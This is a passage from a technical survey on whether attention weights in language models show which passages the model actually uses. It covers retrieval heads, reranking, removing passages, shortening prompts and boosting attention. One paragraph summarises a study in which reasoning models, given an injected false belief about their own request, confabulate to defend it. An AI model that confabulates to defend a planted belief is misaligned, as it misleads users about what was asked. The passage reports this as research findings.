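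Suppose that one head gives 0.30 of its attention to the gold passage and 0.35 to a distractor, while a second head gives them 0.10 and 0.01. The query-focused score prefers the first head, although it ranks the passages in the wrong order. Tran and colleagues instead compare the gold passage with the distractors:

$$S(h) = \frac{e^{s^h(d^+)/t}}{e^{s^h(d^+)/t} + \sum_i e^{s^h(d_i^-)/t}}$$

Here *s* is the attention that a passage receives in head *h*, *d*⁺ is the gold passage, the *d*⁻ are the distractors, and *t* controls how sensitive the score is to differences in attention. With *t* = 0.1, the first head scores 0.38 and the second 0.71.

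They kept eight heads per model, fewer than 1% of the total, mostly in the middle layers. Removing the last half of the layers hardly changed the rankings. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, SelfElicit scored evidence above other text 70% of the time when it used the first half of the layers and 92% when it used the last half. One possible reason is that SelfElicit averages over all the heads in a layer, so a few good heads in an earlier layer would have little effect on its scores.

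The comparison with distractors matters most on Quora, where the task is to find duplicates of a question among many similar ones. These are the nDCG@10 scores for Qwen3 4B:

| Ranking | Quora | Average of 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original search results | 86.7 | 49.1 |
| All heads | 71.3 | 49.2 |
| Query-focused heads | 61.0 | 48.6 |
| Contrastive heads | 81.2 | 52.4 |

On Quora, contrastive heads ranked the search results much better than query-focused heads did, but the original search order was better than either. Reranking by attention can improve rankings on average but worsen them when the wrong results are very similar to the right ones.

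Liu and colleagues tested SelfElicit by adding related but irrelevant Wikipedia text to HotpotQA questions, which made the contexts about 15 times as long. SelfElicit then typically marked less than 10% of the text and still improved the answers, but accuracy was clearly lower than with short contexts. They say that few of the marked sentences came from the added text, but their paper has the placeholder "TK%" where the figure should be.

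### Evidence for a second step

Some evidence has little obvious connection to the question. To answer "Where did the author of *Princeps Pastorum* die?", a model has to identify the author as Pope John XXIII from one passage and then find his biography, even though his name isn't in the question. Researchers call John XXIII the bridge entity, and MuSiQue questions can involve up to three bridge entities in a row.

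Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Route*, studied how Qwen3 4B handles these questions before it writes anything. They selected 8 of its 1,152 heads and measured, at each word of the question, how much of a head's output came from the mentions of each person, place or thing in the passages. Unlike a plain attention weight, this measure takes the value vectors into account. The table shows how often the right entities were among the top five candidates:

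| Entities to find | Reading at every word of the question | Reading at its last token |
|---|---|---|
| Second bridge of a three-step question | 85.3% | 52.3% |
| Third bridge of a four-step question | 85.0% | 36.2% |
| All bridges of a three-step question | 79.8% | 42.3% |
| All bridges of a four-step question | 75.6% | 16.5% |

For the first bridge, reading only at the last token lowered the result by just 10 to 12 percentage points. The model had evidently identified many of the later bridges too, but the connection appeared at the words describing them and had faded by the end of the question. In the example, the words "the author of *Princeps Pastorum*" would draw on the mention of John XXIII.

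Any method that reads attention at a single position, as SelfElicit does, has this weakness. Chen and colleagues' results partly support this. Using only the last question token lowered scores by 14 points on MuSiQue and 20 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 8 on SciFact, but it also lowered them by 14 on FiQA, whose questions do not need several steps. SelfElicit can still sometimes find second-step evidence. In one example, the question is which South Australian city Walter Giffen's suburb belongs to. Llama first answered "Norwood", which is the suburb, and corrected this to "Adelaide" after SelfElicit put markers around the sentence linking the two.

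*Re3Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by changing the source of the attention. One model first reads the question and the candidate passages and writes out its reasoning, which can include bridge entities missing from the question. A second model then ranks the passages by the attention they receive from that reasoning in just two attention heads. The version with 4 billion parameters placed an average of 76.7% of the relevant passages in the top three across nine tests, 3.3 percentage points more than QRRanker.

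Part of the search is done before this ranking begins, because the model that writes the reasoning has already read every passage. The ranking's success shows that attention from a piece of text goes to passages that match its names and facts, but not that the attention heads could have found the same passages from the question alone.

### Position

A passage's position in the prompt also affects how much attention it gets. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) found that moving the evidence for MuSiQue questions from the beginning of the context to the end reduced the accuracy of Mistral's Ministral 8B by 14.75%. The distance between two pieces of evidence made little difference. When one was in a good position and the other in a bad one, accuracy fell towards the level for the bad position, as expected if a model needs both facts and misses one.

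Subtracting an "N/A" run makes a ranking less sensitive to position, but it does not change the attention weights that the model uses when it answers. Changing those weights requires changing the prompt. *Attention Basin* (2025) did this by reordering five retrieved documents to put the most informative ones where the model's attention is strongest. This improved answers to questions that need several documents, in models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

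## Is the passage with the most attention the one the model used?

Attention is often high on the sentences that answer a question, but the model may still take its answer from somewhere else. A head can give a passage a large weight and pass on very little of it, because value vectors differ in length and direction. Other heads can also cancel what it passes on. Suppose one head attends to "Lisbon" in the prompt and raises the model's score for the answer "Lisbon" by 2, while another attends to the same word and lowers that score by 2. Together, the two heads leave the score unchanged, even though both attend to the word.

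Information may also have moved to later tokens before the model answers. If the representation of the question's last word already contains a fact from the third sentence, the model can get the fact from there and hardly attend to the third sentence. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) raises this possibility for models that select which parts of a prompt stay visible. The visible tokens attended to the full text earlier, so their stored keys and values may contain some information from the hidden parts.

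In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that changing a text classifier's attention weights often has little effect on its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this does not rule out attention as an explanation. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that the debate has continued since.

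Interventions give better evidence than attention weights alone, because high attention alongside correct answers shows only a correlation. If the answer changes when researchers remove a passage, the passage was necessary for that answer. If the model can still answer when given only that passage, the passage was sufficient.

### Removing a passage

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, asked whether attention weights can predict what happens when part of a prompt disappears. Their method, AT2, gives each attention head a coefficient θ and scores a source (a token or sentence) by its weighted attention:

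$$w_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s_i), \qquad \hat f(v) = \sum_i v_i\, w_i$$

Here *a* is the attention that source *i* receives in head *h* of layer ℓ, averaged over the tokens of the response. The number *v* is 1 if the source is in the prompt and 0 if it is missing. The sum on the right is the method's prediction for a prompt with some sources missing.

The coefficients matter because a few heads can distort an average. Suppose that source A gets weights of 0.20 and 0.05 from two heads, and source B gets 0.02 and 0.60. Plain averaging ranks B first, with 0.31 against 0.125. If removals show that only the first head is informative, training might give the heads coefficients of 1 and 0.1. A then ranks first, with 0.205 against 0.08.

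Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples. For each example, they removed sources at random 32 times, dropping each source with probability one half. They then computed the probability *p* that the model would still write its original response, and chose the coefficients whose predictions correlated most strongly with log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

They then tested the method on news summaries and three sets of questions with supplied text, using 400 examples from each. They measured how far the log-probability of the response fell after they removed the five highest-scoring sources. For example, if the probability fell from 0.5 to 0.05, the log-probability fell by 2.3. They also measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of many random removals.

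On both measures, AT2 beat plain averaged attention in Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. It performed about as well as using many removals to fit a new model to each example, which takes at least 32 extra runs per example. Averaged attention did especially badly in Phi-3.5-mini. When that model generated the length of a player's shortest field goal, averaging gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 picked out tokens related to the answer. AT2 worked about as well with coefficients learned from general instructions as with those learned from the task itself.

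The removals show which sources the response needed, while the attention weights only predict this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid the removed tokens in every layer and head, so the removals also capture any effect a source has through other tokens. AT2 uses only the attention from the response, and its success suggests that this attention reflects much of a source's total effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AT2 misses interactions between tokens. It can also credit evidence for an answer the model did not give, because a model choosing between "cat" and "dog" may attend to the evidence for both.

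Removing one sentence at a time can fail to show that the model uses a fact if the context repeats that fact. Suppose that two sentences state the same fact, and the model answers correctly with probability 0.9 if it sees at least one of them and 0.1 if it sees neither. Removing either sentence alone has no effect, although the model needs one of the two. Removing sentences at random does show an effect. The average probability is 0.9 when the first sentence is present and 0.5 when it is absent, because the second sentence is also absent half the time.

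Parametric knowledge causes a similar problem. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that a model that saw the material in a supplied document during training can agree with the document entirely from memory. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tried to use attribution scores to tell whether a passage contributed through the context or through what the model had learned, but every method it adapted for this scored about 0.5, close to chance.

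Another test is to remove attention heads instead of text. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks heads by how much they raise the correct answer's score by drawing on the planted passage rather than other text. In six models, a few heads had large positive scores and most were near zero. Switching off the top heads sharply reduced retrieval but left answers from parametric knowledge intact. Switching off up to 50 of the lowest-scoring heads affected neither. This is good evidence that the top heads are necessary for using the context, and it separates contextual from parametric knowledge much more cleanly than overwriting massive values did.

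A small amount of attention can have a large effect. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) studied how two reasoning models identify the topic of a request. The last few positions of the prompt accounted for only 6–8% of the attention to the word naming the topic. Blocking just that attention made the 7-billion-parameter model fail to identify the topic in 92% of cases, compared with 25% for the 14-billion-parameter model. When the researchers injected a false belief about the topic, blocking attention to the true topic no longer mattered in either model. The experiment used only eight pairs of topics, with three responses for each condition, but it shows that how much the same attention matters can depend on the situation.

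### Keeping only what attention selects

If attention can be used to identify everything the model needs, removing the rest of the text should not make its answers worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on 4,000 HotpotQA questions by keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest. The model answered better with these passages than with the full set, and better than with passages selected by averaged attention.

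*ILRe* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selects tokens instead of passages, using the question's attention in a single layer. It scores each context token by the largest attention weight that token receives from any question token in any head. It then smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens to avoid splitting phrases, keeps the highest-scoring tokens up to a fixed limit, and gives them to the model as a new, shorter prompt.

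Their best layer can be very early, such as the third of 32 in a long-context version of Llama 3.1 8B. SelfElicit's averages were of little use in early layers, but taking the maximum across heads can pick out a single useful one.

Liang and colleagues tested that model on RULER, the set of artificial long-context tasks, keeping 4,000 tokens of each input. On 128,000-token inputs, the model scored 84.0 with the shortened text and 70.2 with the full text. It scored 57.9 when a conventional search system selected the same amount of text. With ILRe, it still scored 79.8 on million-token inputs.

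Questions about ordinary documents are a harder test. These are the scores of Qwen2.5 7B when each method keeps about 2,000 tokens:

| What the model keeps | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Questions about stories | Matching a summary to a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 58.0 | 46.9 | 30.5 | 29.3 | 100 |
| Text chosen by ILRe | 56.7 | 45.7 | 32.6 | 20.5 | 69.0 |
| Cache entries chosen by attention (SnapKV) | 55.1 | 42.1 | 32.7 | 28.4 | 100 |
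| Text chosen by a search system | 50.9 | 41.1 | 24.8 | 19.8 | 61.5 |
| First and latest cache entries (StreamingLLM) | 41.6 | 35.1 | 19.6 | 23.2 | 34.5 |

On the first three tests, the selected text is nearly sufficient. The contrast with the full text is smaller than it looks, because StreamingLLM selects tokens without using the question and still scores 41.6 on HotpotQA. Some of its answers probably come from parametric knowledge, and sometimes the evidence is among the latest tokens. The full text scores 16.4 points higher than StreamingLLM, and ILRe scores 15.1 points higher.

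SnapKV is a less strict test of sufficiency than ILRe. It discards cache entries only after the model has read the full text, so the remaining entries may hold information from the discarded ones. In ILRe's second reading, the model never sees the discarded text. This may be why SnapKV does so much better on stories and on matching summaries to paragraphs. Another possible reason is that ILRe sometimes deletes the paragraph numbers, or leaves fragments of a story that make little sense by themselves.

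Even a perfect score for ILRe would not show how the model answers from the full text, because the shortened prompt is a new input that the model may process differently. On RULER it evidently does, since its answers improve when the prompt is shortened.

Some newer models are built to read only part of their context. *CoWindow Attention* (2026) compares several such designs at 14 billion parameters on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. DSA, which picks a limited number of tokens for each query, found a single hidden fact every time, as full attention did. On RULER's question answering, DSA scored 51.4, compared with 56.3 for full attention. A selection that is enough to find one fact can therefore miss something a harder question needs.

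### Raising attention to a passage

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for the parts of a model that copy an answer from a supplied text. They took 1,000 factual questions from an existing dataset, had Llama 3 70B write a context for each, and changed the answer in the context, for example from "The Space Needle is in Seattle" to "The Space Needle is in New York". If the model answers "New York", it must have used the context. In a second version, they replaced the answer with something meaningless, such as a dash, and the model answered "Seattle" from parametric knowledge.

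To find the responsible components, they ran the model again with an unrelated question and context, then copied the output of one component at a time from this run into the original one. A component matters if copying its output makes the original answer unlikely. In Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3, about 10 heads were enough to disrupt answers from the context almost completely, whereas disrupting answers from memory took more than 30. Feed-forward blocks also mattered more for memory. Cutting the connections of the context components lowered accuracy on three ordinary question sets, including HotpotQA, more than cutting random ones did, which is evidence that the context components are necessary.

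Basu and colleagues then took the questions the model had answered from memory and multiplied the attention weights on the replaced word in the layers that matter most for using the context. The model now gave the word from the context in 92% of cases. When they instead overwrote the main feed-forward blocks for memory with average values, it did so in 68% of cases.

Extra attention in these layers is therefore enough to make the model copy a word, at least in this setting. The result is weaker evidence about understanding a passage, because the copied word was often as meaningless as a dash. Raising attention to another word in the same sentence would test whether the model copies whatever the researchers make it attend to.

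One of these heads attended strongly to the replaced word even before the intervention, while the model was answering from memory. Strong attention to the word therefore didn't mean that the model would use it. The researchers then told the model which sentence this head attended to, much as SelfElicit does with markers. This raised accuracy on ordinary question sets by up to 9%.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYSCO*, raise attention automatically while a model writes. Before each new token, they read the attention weights of the query-focused heads and select the smallest set of tokens that receives at least 95% or 97.5% of that attention, up to 8,192 tokens. They then multiply the unnormalised weight of each selected token by a factor β in every head. If the selected tokens had a total weight *w* in some head, their new weight is

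$$w' = \frac{\beta w}{\beta w + 1 - w}$$

With β = 3, a passage that had 2% of a head's attention would get 5.8%. But the published procedure does not exclude the sink from the selection. If a sink with 60% of the attention is also selected, its share rises to 80% and the passage's rises only to 2.7%. In that case, the method may work mostly by taking attention away from the remaining tokens.

Ye and colleagues developed it after studying a task in which the model follows a path through a long list of links, with one link out of each place. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The query-focused heads still ranked the correct link in the top 5% at most steps, but longer lists sharply diluted the share of attention it received.

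The method improved Qwen3 8B on several tasks, and two controls show which parts of it matter:

| Method | Following a path, 16,000 tokens | Reasoning about long documents (LongBench v2), 64,000 | Multiple-choice questions about novels, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 | 43.4 | 61 |
| DySCO | 33 | 51.2 | 66 |
| DySCO with random heads | 20 | 47.0 | 63 |
| DySCO with the same tokens throughout | 23 | 47.5 | 64 |

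In the path task, almost all of the gain depends on choosing the right heads and updating the selection at each step. On LongBench v2, choosing heads at random still gives nearly half of the gain, so part of the benefit there may come from concentrating attention on fewer tokens. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HotpotQA with 128,000 tokens of context rose from 46% to 52%.

These results are causal evidence that too little attention to relevant text limits accuracy, but more attention is not always enough. With extra attention, Qwen3 8B's accuracy on paths in 32,000 tokens rose only from 1% to 2%.

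*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) also finds that dilution matters, but its evidence is correlational. Across 126,473 trials, attention on the evidence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in accuracy loss, depending on the model, while context length accounted for 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy held up until attention on the evidence fell to about half its short-context level, then dropped abruptly. In contexts without conflicting information, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, so it predicts accuracy loss well mainly when other passages compete with the evidence.

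### Training the retrieval heads

*From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) used retrieval heads to improve a model through training. Its method, RetMask, has the model answer ordinary user requests twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads switched off, and then trains it to prefer the normal response. The requests averaged only 64 tokens, and the training data included no long documents.

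They tested the results on HELMET, which covers seven kinds of long-context task. These are the scores of Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens, by the source of the response that the model learned to avoid:

| Source of the avoided response | Average of all seven | Answers with citations | Re-ranking passages | Questions about long documents | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no extra training) | 46.4 | 3.1 | 13.7 | 42.7 | 27.8 |
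| Retrieval heads off | 48.7 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 33.5 |
| As many other heads off | 47.2 | 3.5 | 11.4 | 40.9 | 34.6 |
| A smaller model | 47.5 | 4.2 | 13.4 | 43.2 | 33.1 |

Summaries contributed most to the rise in the average, but they improved even more when the model was trained to avoid responses from a model with other heads switched off. The best evidence that retrieval heads play a special role comes from re-ranking, where only RetMask helped. Question answering improved by about one point. On another HELMET task, answering questions from retrieved documents, training against the smaller model worked better than RetMask (60.8 compared with 59.7).

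After training, the heads that Ma and Okazaki had switched off copied more of the relevant text, while other heads hardly changed. This is only a correlation. The training could change weights throughout the model, so something else may have caused the better scores. Switching off the same heads in the trained model would test whether its advantage depends on them.

In Qwen3 8B, the average rose only from 44.7 to 45.6, and switching off randomly chosen heads gave 45.9. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to the model spreading retrieval over many heads. When they switch off the strongest ones, the others partly compensate, so the two responses differ less. Heads that help with retrieval are therefore not always necessary for it.

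### The right sentence and the wrong answer

Models can attend to the evidence and still answer wrongly, as the SelfElicit experiments showed for text. The same happens in models that work with images. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) compared attention with regions of pictures that people had marked as evidence. The deeper layers consistently gave these regions more attention, whether or not the answer was right. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) found that when models read text from images, their attention to the evidence was almost as strong before wrong answers as before right ones.

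These comparisons are correlational, and they measure relative attention. The evidence may get more attention than the text around it but still too little for the model to use it, as in the path task of Ye and colleagues. When a model gives a wrong answer despite relatively high attention to the evidence, too little attention may therefore still be the cause.

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) traces the error further by having models read a series of letters and report whether the current letter matched the one two or three places earlier. When the models missed a true match, the relevant heads were usually attending to the correct earlier line. The researchers trained a classifier on correct trials to read the answer from these heads' outputs, then applied it to the misses. In 41% to 57% of the misses, depending on the model, attention was on the right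 line but the classifier read the wrong answer from the outputs. In another 27% to 43%, it read the right answer, which later layers then lost.

More attention would probably not help when later layers lose an answer that the attention heads have already passed on. But the classifier may have read a signal that those layers could not use. Copying the heads' outputs from a correct trial into one the model got wrong would test this. If the model still answered wrongly, the failure would have to occur after the heads.
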